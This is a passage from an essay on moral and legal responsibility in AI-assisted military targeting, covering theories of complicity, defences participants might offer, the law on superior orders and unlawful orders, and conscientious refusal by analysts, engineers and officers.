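Thompson concedes that the individual faults may still seem too small for the disaster. He therefore also holds people responsible for an organisation's design if they knew it was faulty and had the power to change it. He would appoint independent, well-informed overseers too, so that everyone knows in advance whose job it is to find such faults. Whoever shrank Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm probably bears some responsibility for the weaker checks before the school strike, even if they had never heard of Minab.

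### Taking part

The philosopher of law Christopher Kutz offers another way to assign responsibility when many people contribute to a harm. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, which caused a firestorm that consumed the city. He holds every participant accountable for the firestorm as something they did together, though no one did it alone, because each intended to take part in the bombing. He calls this a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group does together.

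In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer recounts Kutz's example of Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings. The US Defense Department funds her university laboratory, and her research will probably help to make weapons. "I only work in the lab," she says. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't intend the work without also intending the project. Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because some people can easily keep the two apart in their minds.

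It also matters what the group is doing. An analyst who labels vehicles takes part in an air campaign. If the commanders have accepted that one listed person in ten will be innocent, then killing some innocent people is part of the campaign he has joined. If a pilot bombs a market against orders, the analyst took no part in that, although his labels helped the campaign as a whole. (Whether joining an unjust war is itself wrong is a matter for the debate on conscientious refusal.)

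Lepora and Goodin require an actual or potential contribution for complicity, whereas Kutz requires only intentional participation. In a targeting cell, nearly everyone who participates also contributes, so the two tests usually give the same result. They can differ when someone's part had no effect.

### "My part made no difference"

An analyst who labelled a small share of the training data might argue:

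1. A person is responsible for a harm only if his or her act made a difference to it.
2. The same people would have died without my labels.
3. So I am not responsible for their deaths.

The first premise has an absurd result. Suppose two analysts independently label a clinic as a barracks, and either label would have been enough to put it on the target list. Neither label made a difference, so neither analyst would be responsible. Thompson avoids this by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient act. That rule works less well for 100 analysts who each label a hundredth of the data, since no single share would be enough. Kutz's principle covers them, because they all knowingly worked on the same project. A critic can reply that an intention with no effects is a weak basis for blaming anyone for a death.

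The second premise is also often false. In the earlier example of a city with 970,000 people who are not fighters, the software wrongly flagged 1% of them. If one analyst's careless labels raise that rate to 1.01%, those labels add 97 innocent people to the list. The change would hardly show in a test of the software.

One person can also make a much larger difference. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he caught a mistake in which the targeting system had misidentified high-school students as potential fighters. The only incriminating evidence in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was an exam list with at least 1,000 names. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) also reports that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check machine translations, but that one officer had seen targeting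 mistakes based on incorrect translations. A translator who skips that check can't assume that their work makes no difference.

The defence is strongest when the contribution played no part in the strike, for instance because the army retired the model before the war. Training records could prove that. Engineers could also retrain the model without one analyst's labels and compare the target lists that the two versions produce. If the names are the same, Lepora and Goodin's approach gives a reason to blame the analyst less, though Kutz would still hold the analyst accountable for taking part.

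### "Someone else would have done it, and less carefully"

The first half of this defence is weak by itself. Thompson points out that if it excuses one person, it also excuses the replacement, and the replacement's replacement, until nobody is responsible. The second half makes it stronger:

1. If I refused this job, someone less careful would do it.
2. That person would cause more wrongful deaths than I do.
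3. A person may do a job if refusing it would lead to more wrongful deaths.
4. So I may do it.

People who say they stayed in a post to keep out someone worse admit that they contributed, and they justify the contribution rather than deny responsibility for it. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of notes on the 1980 article, mentions Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who gave this reason for staying.

An officer may defend her part in algorithmic targeting by arguing that if she refused, she would be replaced by someone less careful. Whether she would be replaced depends on her job. An army can replace a junior analyst in a day, but might need months to replace the only engineer who can retrain a model. The claim to be more careful can't be true of everyone, since replacements from the same unit will on average be about as careful as the people they replace. An officer who uses this defence should be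 able to show that her error rate is lower than her colleagues' on similar files.

Even an unusually careful officer may be wrong about the second premise, because careful work can prolong a bad system. Suppose she keeps a program running that wrongly lists 100 people a week. A careless successor would have let it wrongly list 400 a week, but the errors would have been so obvious that the command would have withdrawn the program after two weeks. The program would then have listed 800 innocent people under the successor, compared with 5,200 in a year under her. Her defence is much stronger if the command would have tolerated the errors indefinitely. She therefore needs evidence about how her superiors respond to mistakes as well as about her own work.

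The third premise concerns only the number of deaths. Many people think one should not do certain things, such as deliberately killing a child, even to stop someone else from doing more of them. The defence is therefore more plausible for an officer who makes an imperfect process safer than for one who helps to kill people she knows are civilians.

### "I stayed to limit the harm"

A military lawyer might say that she cleared a procedure she disliked because staying allowed her to stop some of the worst strikes. Her argument needs three premises:

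1. By staying, I prevent some wrongful deaths.
2. I prevent more of them than my work makes possible.
3. I have no better way to prevent them.
4. So I am right to stay.

Lepora and Goodin accept that this can succeed. Their example is Oskar Schindler, the industrialist who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. They write that complicity may be the best choice in a bad situation, but that the lesser evil is still an evil. A lawyer who stays for good reasons may still owe the victims an honest account of what she cleared.

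The second premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose she stops five wrongful strikes in a month. If the commander would have cancelled 20 wrongful strikes without her, for lack of a lawyer's approval, her presence has allowed 15 more to go ahead. If he would have cancelled none, she has prevented five. A dated record of her objections and their results would help show which is closer to the truth. A limit set in advance, such as leaving if the commander overruled her on three clearly unlawful strikes, would also help, because people easily find reasons to stay a little longer.

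Pauer-Studer discusses Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Morgen stayed in the organisation and achieved little. He prosecuted camp officers for corruption and for killings outside official orders, and he arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders. He took real risks but never came close to stopping the extermination, and his main trial served Himmler's aim of deterring corruption in the camps.

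In Pauer-Studer's view, Morgen was complicit because he saw himself as a judge pursuing justice in an institution that made justice impossible. The same test, whether an institution lets people do what they believe they are doing, can apply to an army that does not resemble the SS. A lawyer who says she keeps strikes lawful is right only if her commander sometimes changes a strike on her advice. If he never does, her role mainly makes his decisions look legal. The test is less useful for someone who knows her role is a sham and stays to obstruct the institution, because she has no illusions about what she is doing. Her defence depends on whether the obstruction works.

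### How complicit is the engineer?

Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as:

Blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here covers how freely the person acted and what she knew. If responsibility is zero, for instance because someone forced her at gunpoint, blame is zero too. If she doesn't share the wrongdoers' purpose, the second part of the formula is zero, but the first may still be large. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can only show how they interact. Oddly, as the formula is written, sharing the purpose of a petty theft could add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre.

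If an air force engineer maintains a model that scores people and her command attacks everyone above the threshold without checking the files, the command is recklessly failing to verify its targets.

- **Knowledge.** She ran the accuracy test, so she knows that one name in ten is wrong, and she has heard that reviewers skip the checks. This raises her complicity considerably. If she maintained only the servers and had no reason to suspect how the army used the scores, it would be much lower.
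- **Closeness to the harm.** A reviewer, a commander and a pilot all act after her, and any of them could stop an attack. That lowers her complicity. But if they have orders not to check, they offer the victims less protection than the organisation chart suggests.
- **Replaceability.** If nobody else can keep the model running, her contribution is essential. If 12 colleagues could, it matters less, though she can't use that fact to excuse all 13 of them.
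- **Shared aim.** She wants to win the war but doesn't want innocent people to die. Sharing the first aim is not the same as sharing the second, so this factor adds little.

She is therefore clearly complicit, though less to blame than the people who ordered the attacks. It also matters whether the army lets her undo her contribution by correcting or withdrawing the model before the next strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the Israeli model while it was in use.

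The officer who sets the threshold is in a worse moral position. Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that people who adjust these values can expand who counts as a target while the process still appears objective. An officer who lowers the threshold to meet a quota, knowing that nobody will check the extra names, helps to make the plan, so he may be a principal in the wrongdoing even though he never sees a target's file.

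### Resistance or dirty hands

Writers disagree about what people in these positions should do once they realise they are contributing to a wrong. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that personal responsibility requires them to resist rather than stay silent, even when this conflicts with professional duty or the chain of command. In Radeljić's view, a commander must ask whether using the system fits his own moral commitments, and an engineer must resist or blow the whistle if it facilitates genocide.

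If the wrong is genocide, Radeljić's conclusion is hard to reject, because almost no military benefit could justify helping with it. But his argument depends on describing the war in Gaza as genocide, a description Israel rejects, and it offers less guidance on smaller wrongs. For example, an engineer who discovers one faulty data source may do more good by repairing it than by resigning.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that commanders can't avoid tragic choices. He draws on the idea of "dirty hands", that a leader may be justified in causing harm to prevent something worse and still be morally burdened by it. He argues that a commander who refuses to use AI can also have dirty hands if the software would have spared civilians. In his view, developers, operators and commanders must each answer for their own part, even though the work is divided among them.

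Filler's argument covers only harm that is justified in the first place. A commander who skips a feasible check is reckless, and remorse doesn't make the resulting harm justified. The claim that refusing AI leads to more civilian deaths also needs evidence, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. Filler writes mainly about commanders, who can choose between several plans, whereas a junior analyst may only be able to do the work, protest or refuse.

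On both views, neither software nor an organisation can take over a person's responsibility, so the views conflict less than they seem to. The choice between them depends largely on whether the wrong is accidental or a matter of policy. If an army tries to verify its targets and sometimes fails, a contributor who stays and corrects mistakes is probably doing the right thing. If its policy is to attack without checking, careful work on the target list helps carry out that policy, and the contributor needs strong evidence that staying saves more people than it endangers.

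## Unlawful orders and the duty to disobey

A service member who concludes that her army attacks people without checking may be under orders to help. Military law requires her to obey lawful orders, but a court can convict her for carrying out some unlawful ones, so she has to be able to tell the two apart.

### The presumption that orders are lawful

Armed forces presume that orders are lawful. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer can lead to years in prison, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death.

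One reason to presume that orders are lawful is discipline, since a unit could hardly fight if its members debated every instruction. Another is that superiors usually know more than the people they command. The second reason is weaker in algorithmic targeting, where a commander may order a strike after seeing only a summary of the file, while a lower-ranking analyst has seen the images.

The presumption that orders are lawful can also conflict with the rule of doubt, which presumes that a person is a civilian. If a captain orders a lieutenant to approve a strike on a flagged man who may be a civilian, the lieutenant would have to presume both that the order is lawful and that the man is a civilian. Lawyers can reconcile the two rules by saying that the rule of doubt binds whoever decides on the attack, and that subordinates may rely on that decision. But this works only if somebody senior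 has considered the doubt.

### Superior orders after Nuremberg

"Superior orders" is the plea that a defendant isn't guilty because he was following orders from someone with authority over him. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, rejected this plea. Under Article 8, a defendant's obedience to orders "shall not free him from responsibility", though judges could reduce his sentence because of it. In its judgment, the tribunal wrote that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible".

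The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, restored a narrow version of the defence of superior orders. Under Article 33, an order excuses a defendant only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he "did not know that the order was unlawful", and it "was not manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence matters for war crimes, the most likely charge after a strike on the wrong building. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but their own law contains similar tests.

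Article 33 only determines whom the court may punish afterwards. It gives nobody a right to refuse an order, so whether a soldier may refuse depends on his own country's law.

### The black flag over Kafr Qasim

The best-known test of manifest illegality comes from an Israeli military court. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead 48 Arab civilians, 23 of them children, in the village of Kafr Qasim. Many were coming home unaware of a new curfew. The men who fired had orders to shoot anyone who broke it. Some commanders in nearby villages received the same orders but held their fire.

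In 1958 the court convicted eight of the men, although all were free by early 1960. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order flies above it "like a black flag", warning that the order is forbidden. Illegality that is "hidden or half-hidden", or that only legal experts can detect, does not meet his standard. He required it to be obvious to any eye that is not blind and revolting to any heart that is not corrupt.

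Halevy's black flag test suits a policeman with a rifle who can see a cart full of farm workers much better than it suits a reviewer with a list. If a name and a score seldom trouble anyone, the reviewer will feel no revulsion even when the order behind the list is terrible. A court could reply that the test is what a normal person would feel on understanding the order, not what this reviewer felt. But then the reviewer has to work out what the order will do to people she cannot see, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

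### American and German rules

American courts judge obedience to an unlawful order by what an ordinary person would have known. In Vietnam, Private First Class Charles Keenan shot a Vietnamese man on the orders of a corporal. The Court of Military Appeals held that the order could not justify the killing if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding would know it to be illegal". The current rule for courts-martial is almost the same, but it also denies the defence of superior orders to anyone who actually knew that the order was unlawful. Under the Defense Department's law of war manual, service members "must refuse to comply with clearly illegal orders" to violate the laws of war, but they have no general duty to screen orders for doubtful legal points.

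For an American officer, the rules work out roughly like this:

| The order | If she obeys | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Punishable disobedience |
| Unlawful, but she doesn't know it and it isn't obvious | Superior orders is a defence | No offence, provided the court agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Unlawful, and she knows it or it is obvious | Superior orders is no defence | No offence, and she had a duty to refuse |

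The middle row gives an officer in doubt an incentive to obey. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that a strike is unlawful, but it is not obviously unlawful. If she obeys, she has a defence either way, and the man on the list bears the whole risk. If she refuses, she bears most of the risk herself, because by her own estimate there is a 60% chance that she has disobeyed a lawful order.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard contrast the American rule with a wider German one, under which an order must respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Under Germany's Soldiers Act, a soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose, and must refuse one that would involve committing a crime. If he obeys a criminal order, he is guilty only if he realised it was criminal or if this was obvious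 from the circumstances known to him.

The German rule therefore lets soldiers refuse more orders, but hardly changes who is guilty for obeying. A German officer might argue that killing people on the basis of a score violates their dignity, but she would have to risk refusing without knowing whether a court would agree.

### The argument from hidden error

All these tests depend on what the subordinate knows or what is obvious to her. Someone could therefore argue that they almost never apply to targeting software:

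1. An operator has a legal duty to disobey only when an order is manifestly unlawful.
2. When software recommends the wrong target, the fault lies in data that the operator cannot see.
3. So an operator who receives such a target almost never has a duty to disobey.

In a case like the Minab strike, a crew that launches a missile at a set of coordinates has no way to tell a barracks from a school. The crew may not even need to plead superior orders, because the crime is deliberately attacking civilians, and someone who honestly believes he is firing at a barracks does not intend to do that.

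The first premise is too narrow, because actual knowledge also removes the defence. If the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site had later been ordered to put the building on a strike list, and had remembered her note, she could not have defended herself by saying that the error was invisible to everyone else. Because the duty to disobey partly depends on what each person knows, a data specialist who has seen a model fail on one district may have to refuse an order that a pilot could obey innocently. This also gives officers a motive not to learn about errors, although American courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

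The second premise does not distinguish data an operator can't see from data she didn't look at. She may be able to check the age of a record with one click. How much she can see also depends on her job, so the premise is true of most missile crews, often false of reviewers with access to the sources, and false of a pilot whose video shows children in the yard.

### Officers who must verify

The argument also leaves out every duty except disobedience. Those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to verify its targets, even if no one has shown that the attack is unlawful. A reviewer who has an unanswered doubt and time to resolve it therefore can't defend herself by saying that the order wasn't manifestly unlawful.

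Armed forces differ on how far down the ranks this duty reaches. Grimal and Pollard compare six countries' military manuals. A German manual requires "every responsible military leader" to verify that an objective is military, whereas American doctrine calls for reasonable precautions. One British rule covers those who "plan, decide upon or execute an attack", which seems to include the weapon crew. Grimal and Pollard concede that the difference between "reasonable" and "necessary" precautions may be hard to find in practice.

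This reply defeats the argument as it applies to reviewers and commanders, but it is much weaker for a crew working from coordinates, because a duty to do what is feasible requires little of people who can check almost nothing. Failing to take precautions is also not a separate crime under the Rome Statute, so an officer who neglects to verify a target may face discipline, or no penalty at all, unless prosecutors can show that she committed another offence.

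### An order not to check

An officer with a duty to verify targets can receive an order that prevents her from doing so. Suppose a commander tells his reviewers to approve every name above a certain score without opening the sources. That instruction may be unlawful even though no single name on the list looks unlawful.

A general rule can be manifestly unlawful before anyone knows who will die because of it. An order to take no prisoners is the classic example. The policemen at Kafr Qasim also received a general rule and had no list of victims. But they could see that the people in front of them were harmless, whereas a reviewer who obeys a rule against checking knows only that some of the people on her list will be harmless.

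An ordinary person can understand that approving names from a list with a known error rate will lead to innocent deaths. But the error rate alone isn't enough to show that an order to approve them is unlawful, because a commander could fairly answer that every war involves foreseeable mistakes. The order is unlawful if it forbids checks that the unit could feasibly make, and it is more obviously unlawful the easier those checks are and the more mistakes they would catch.

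The rule about Lavender that officers described to Abraham would be a hard case. The Israeli army disputes their account, but if they are right, its lawyers could say that the hand-checked sample was the verification and that the pace of the war made individual checks unfeasible. That argument is doubtful, because a sample can show how many names are wrong but not which ones. But a junior officer who heard it from a lawyer could reasonably think the order's legality was an open question, and an order whose legality is open to question is not manifestly illegal.

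Some orders would be clearly wrong even to a reviewer with no legal training. A commander might order her to ignore a recent photograph of a playground because the target list is due at noon, or to record a check that she never made.

### A moral duty without a legal one

The law has good reasons to require disobedience only when an order is obviously unlawful. It would be unfair to imprison a 20-year-old for misjudging a question that divides lawyers, and dangerous to let every soldier act on their own theory of proportionality. These are reasons for courts not to punish people who obeyed, but they don't show that obeying was right.

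Suppose a reviewer sees that a flagged man runs a pharmacy, reports this, and is ordered to approve the strike anyway. The order may not be manifestly unlawful, because her commander could have other intelligence. She still has a strong moral reason not to approve the strike until he tells her that he does. If he refuses to say, she may have a moral duty to decline, even though a court would have excused her for obeying. The debate on conscientious refusal covers whether the law should protect people who refuse lawful orders.

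But moral duties also depend on knowledge. A missile crew with no reason to suspect the mistake had no moral duty to refuse that launch either. The moral reply extends the duty to disobey from obvious illegality to serious suspicion, but not to errors that nobody in the operator's position could have suspected. In those cases the argument from hidden error is correct, and the people who could have found the error are responsible.

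### Is a recommendation ever an order?

An order comes from someone with authority over the person who receives it. Targeting software has no such authority, so an officer who rejects its recommendation isn't disobeying an order, and she can't plead superior orders if she follows it. The recommendation may help to explain a mistake, but in law the approval is her own decision.

A recommendation becomes an order when a commander adopts it. If a colonel tells his staff to strike the first 50 targets on the list, the order covers all 50 even if he has read only five of the files. The presumption of lawfulness then applies to targets that no superior has examined, and anyone who refuses risks punishment. The colonel is also responsible for ordering the attacks. His staff should ask whether he has reviewed each file, because they can reasonably rely on his judgement only where he has exercised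 it.

When a standing instruction tells reviewers to treat a targeting program's output as approved, each new name carries the commander's authority, even though he doesn't know the program has produced it. A weapon crew that receives targets through the same network may be unable to tell whether a person chose them. For the crew, these targets are orders from the commander who set up the system.

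Grimal and Pollard ask whether a future robot could give orders to a human, but mostly discuss machines that refuse human orders. The system they imagine would keep checking the target and the expected civilian harm, and look for motives such as revenge. They think commanders may one day have to use such systems and accept their refusals. Their argument depends on machines they describe as, on the face of it, "conscious", so it offers little guidance about current software.

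In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel objects that a person isn't really obeying the law if a machine prevents him from breaking it. In his view, the machine's refusal takes away the person's capacity to choose compliance, so the person neither complies with the law nor violates it. That seems right about the operator's agency, but blocking the Minab launch would have saved the children, whatever the effect on the crew's agency. A commander who gives an unlawful order has also already made a choice, and a machine that stops him doesn't erase that choice.

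A warning that an officer can override leaves the choice to her but also affects her legal position. If the platform flags a record as years out of date and her commander orders the strike anyway, she can no longer say that the fault was hidden. Better warnings would therefore weaken the argument from hidden error. But if officers come to expect the software to stop every unlawful strike, they may treat the absence of a warning as legal clearance, repeating the mistake some Maven users reportedly made.

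### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, released a video telling service members that they "can refuse illegal orders". President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it sedition. In January 2026 Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings that could reduce his rank and pension. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), the censure also concerned other statements, including Kelly's criticism of strikes on alleged drug boats.

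In February a grand jury declined to charge the six lawmakers, as reported in The Star's *Judge blocks US military from demoting Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* (2026). Kelly had sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing him while the case continued. Hegseth had relied on the rule that service members have weaker free-speech rights because armed forces need obedience. Leon wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that no court had extended that rule to retired personnel.

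The government appealed. At the hearing on 7 May 2026, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. They told the government's lawyer that the video did not appear to encourage anyone to disobey lawful orders. The third judge appeared sympathetic to the government. Leon's injunction was still in force at the time.

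The case concerns what a retired officer may say, so even a final victory for Kelly would not settle which orders a serving officer should refuse. The government argued that Kelly had encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders, and did not defend a duty to obey illegal ones. One of Kelly's lawyers, quoted by News From The States, called the obligation to refuse clearly illegal orders "a bedrock of the law of armed conflict".

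The lawmakers stated the law correctly but did not say which orders they meant, as Good Morning America (2026) noted. Identifying an unlawful order is the difficult part, and a service member who remembered only the slogan might refuse a doubtful order and learn in court that it was lawful. This risk is a reason to teach the test for unlawful orders more fully, but it does little to justify punishing someone for mentioning the duty to disobey them.

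Kelly had criticised a second strike directed at two survivors of one of the boat attacks. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. An operator who can see survivors in the water knows the relevant fact, but the people who launched the missiles at Minab had no such view of the school.

MS NOW's *Troops fighting against Iran and alleged drug smugglers* reported that organisations that help people leave the military as conscientious objectors were seeing a large increase in concerns from service members about the boat strikes and the strikes inside Iran. Some of those involved said they were being asked to violate international law. The increase shows that troops were worried, but it doesn't show whether their orders were illegal or how many of those who raised concerns worked with targeting software.

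Military personnel who call an outside adviser can learn the test for an unlawful order, but they usually can't lawfully describe a classified target file over the phone. This is a bigger problem for a reviewer who suspects that a record is out of date than for someone ordered to fire on survivors, because the reviewer's question can't be answered without the file.

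## Conscientious refusal

Conscientious refusal means openly declining a duty because one believes it is wrong, even if the order is lawful. It is selective when it covers a particular war, mission or method rather than all war. An officer who supports her country's war but won't approve strikes based on an unchecked algorithmic score is a selective refuser. American and Israeli law give her very little protection. German law might give her more, because of the case of a major who refused in 2003 to work on military software.

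### Refusing, evading, protesting and resigning

The duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order comes from the law, and it binds even an officer who has no moral objection. A conscientious refuser relies on her own moral judgement and may accept that the order is legal. Refusers often object on both grounds. In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Zonstien v. Judge-Advocate General* (2002), eight reservists who had refused to serve in the occupied territories first argued that service there was illegal and violated their conscience. They dropped the illegality argument at the hearing.

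Someone who evades a task hides the reason for not doing it. A reviewer might report sick whenever the target list is long, or leave doubtful files at the bottom of the queue. That may delay a strike, but her commander learns nothing about the problem, and the colleague who eventually opens the file doesn't know she had doubts. Resigning means giving up the whole job, whereas someone who refuses a task usually offers to keep doing the rest of the job. Many service members also can't resign when they want to.

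Civil disobedience is breaking the law publicly to change a law or policy, whereas a conscientious refuser, in theory, only wants to avoid taking part in wrongdoing herself. *Civic Conscience, Selective Conscientious Objection and Lack of Choice* argues that this contrast is often misguided, because some people have a "civic conscience". That seems right about targeting, since it would be strange for an officer who thinks a program is getting innocent people killed to care only about keeping her own name off the approvals. But the contrast still matters for what an army can offer her, because a transfer may satisfy someone who wants to stop taking part but not someone who wants the program withdrawn.

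### From all war to one method

Pacifists refuse to fight in any war. Selective refusers may reject one war, as many Americans did with Vietnam, or one mission, such as bombing a particular town. They may also reject one method, such as chemical weapons, in a war they otherwise support.

An officer who refuses to act on algorithmic recommendations is usually refusing a method. The officer declines a duty, such as retraining the model that produces the names or approving names without opening the sources. Rejecting a single name does not count as refusal, because reviewers are supposed to reject names they doubt.

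When a service member refuses to use an algorithmic targeting method, it matters which feature of the method she rejects. If she objects to 20-second reviews, her commander can resolve the objection by giving her ten minutes. If she objects to any software that scores people, extra time won't help, and a command that runs most of its intelligence through such software may have almost no targeting work left for her. She should also be able to explain why the method is worse than the alternative, which may be an informant who is wrong more often. If she is happy to use the same program in the same way against a different enemy, she probably objects to the war rather than the method.

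### Walzer, McMahan and Estlund

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) defends the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight and kill each other, whichever side has the just cause. Walzer holds political leaders responsible for starting the war. Because soldiers usually have little choice about fighting and know little about the reasons for the war, he holds them responsible only for how they fight.

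The officer is therefore responsible for how she fights, and Walzer's view supports her refusing a method better than refusing a whole war. But if soldiers aren't responsible for the war partly because they can't judge its causes, a reviewer could object that she can't judge a model's error rate either. The best answer is that she can see part of the method herself. She may not know how the program computes a score, but she knows that she spends 20 seconds on each file.

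In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan rejects the moral equality of combatants. A bank robber who shoots a guard can't claim self-defence just because the guard had drawn a gun. McMahan argues that, likewise, soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right to life, so invaders who kill them do wrong, even if fear or deception partly excuses them.

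On McMahan's view, a method can be unacceptable even when the cause is just. The pharmacist whose customers include militants has done nothing that makes him liable to attack, whichever side the officer is on. But McMahan isn't a pacifist, and even just wars kill some innocent people, so to justify refusing, the officer needs to show that the method kills more of them than the war's aims can justify, or more than a feasible alternative would.

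McMahan also thinks that soldiers, including volunteers, should have a legal right to refuse selectively. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* says this would give them a third option besides obeying an unjust order or accepting punishment. Refusals might also discourage leaders from starting other unjust wars. The essay adds that soldiers would have to give good reasons for refusing, whereas a doctor who declines to perform abortions need not show that her beliefs are sound.

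A military tribunal asked to judge an objector's reasons is unlikely to rule that its own government's war is unjust. It could more easily find out whether a unit tests its target lists and how long reviewers have to check each target. A right to refuse a method might therefore be easier to administer than a right to refuse a war, although much of the evidence would be classified.

David Estlund defends obedience in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007). His argument is roughly this:

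1. A fair political process that tends to reach the right answer has decided that the country should fight.
2. If such a process makes an honest mistake, its decision still binds the people who carry it out.
3. So a soldier who thinks the war is unjust should normally obey.

Estlund compares the soldier to a jailer who is privately sure that a prisoner is innocent. If the prisoner had a fair trial, the jailer shouldn't simply let him go. One weakness of this comparison is that a court can release a wrongly convicted prisoner, but nobody can reverse a strike. The Supreme Court of Israel made a related argument about democracy in *Milo v. Minister of Defense*, a case on refusal. It held that accepting the majority's authority and sharing burdens equally are both essential to the state.

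When Estlund's argument is applied to a targeting method, it depends on who chose the method and how. A parliament may debate a war, but it rarely debates the score at which a man is put on a target list. If a single commander under pressure for more targets tells reviewers not to open the sources, the vote for war gives that rule little authority. The rule also stops people from finding errors, which makes the right answer less likely, so it doesn't meet the standard in the first premise.

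A defender of obedience can reply that democracies delegate the choice of methods to commanders, and that no army could hold a vote on each one. This reply is much stronger if independent experts have tested the targeting program and legislators can inspect the results. An officer who merely thinks the threshold should have been 90 rather than 85 would then have good reason to obey.

### Discipline, limited knowledge and fairness to comrades

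People who volunteer for military service promise to obey orders, and an armed force needs to rely on that promise. Lacuna answers that promising to do something wrong doesn't make it right, and that nobody who enlists can foresee every order. Leaving can also be hard, since people who do may lose benefits or have to repay loans. Even so, the promise gives an officer reason to carry out orders she merely dislikes, and to raise an objection before her shift rather than during a strike.

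Refusals can also do damage. If only three engineers can maintain a sound program, their refusal could deprive a whole command of it. But a commander can often prevent refusals of a method by improving the method, for instance by restoring a check, although no such improvement would satisfy a pacifist.

Soldiers also see only part of the situation. Lacuna argues that they don't need special information to judge a war, because they have good reason to think that any war that isn't clearly self-defensive is unjust. That seems too simple, since governments usually describe their wars as self-defence and a soldier can't check the intelligence behind the claim. When the objection is to a method, the officer knows better than her superiors how fast her cell approves names, but she may not know that another team corroborates each name before a strike. So she should ask her superiors about other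 checks before she refuses, because their answer may resolve her objection.

The last objection is that refusal is unfair to comrades. If one of 14 reviewers who spend ten minutes on each name refuses and nobody replaces her, the other 13 have a little over nine minutes per name, so her refusal makes their checks slightly worse. Troops waiting for a strike may also be in more danger if it comes late. The argument that she should stay because a replacement would be less careful is a separate one about complicity.

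Fairness matters most when someone who refuses leaves others to face a deadly risk, and a reviewer in an office usually faces no such risk. She can answer much of the complaint that her refusal is unfair by accepting equally burdensome work, such as night shifts checking raw intelligence. Many democracies already require pacifists to do national service instead of fighting.

### American and Israeli law

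The three countries with the most relevant rulings differ mainly on selective refusal:

| | All war | One war | One method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Discharge or noncombatant duty | No exemption | No exemption |
| Israel | The defence minister may grant an exemption | The minister may refuse one | No ruling in *Zonshein* |
| Germany | Constitutional right to refuse | Protection for an officer who refused supporting work | No ruling in the Pfaff case, but some support |

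American law exempts people who object to "war in any form". Guy Gillette said he would fight to defend the United States but not in Vietnam, and in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court upheld the rule against him. The same judgment covered Louis Negre, a Catholic soldier who wanted a discharge because he thought the war was unjust. Justice Thurgood Marshall found "considerable force" in the government's argument that it might be impossible to excuse objectors to particular wars fairly and consistently.

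Pentagon rules require applicants for conscientious objector status to oppose all war, though their reasons may be moral or ethical as well as religious. They can ask for a discharge or noncombatant duties. A chaplain and a mental-health professional interview them, and an investigating officer holds a hearing on whether they are sincere. A reviewer who would willingly approve strikes after proper checks doesn't oppose all war, so she can't honestly qualify. She can ask for a transfer, but her commander can deny it.

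The Israeli case is usually called *Zonshein*, after the first of the eight reservists. Military judicial officers had sentenced them to between 28 and 35 days' detention. The reservists submitted supporting opinions from three professors, including Joseph Raz, a theorist of authority.

Justice Aharon Barak was willing to assume that, as a matter of conscience, refusing one war is essentially no different from refusing all war. Zonshein had compared his orders to giving a religious person non-kosher food. But Barak thought the two kinds of refusal had different consequences. He expected more people to object selectively than to object to all war, and thought it would be harder to tell whether their objections were conscientious or political. Soldiers had refused to serve in southern Lebanon before and were now refusing to serve in the West Bank, and others might later refuse to evacuate a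 settlement. The army might eventually consist of groups that would each serve only in certain places.

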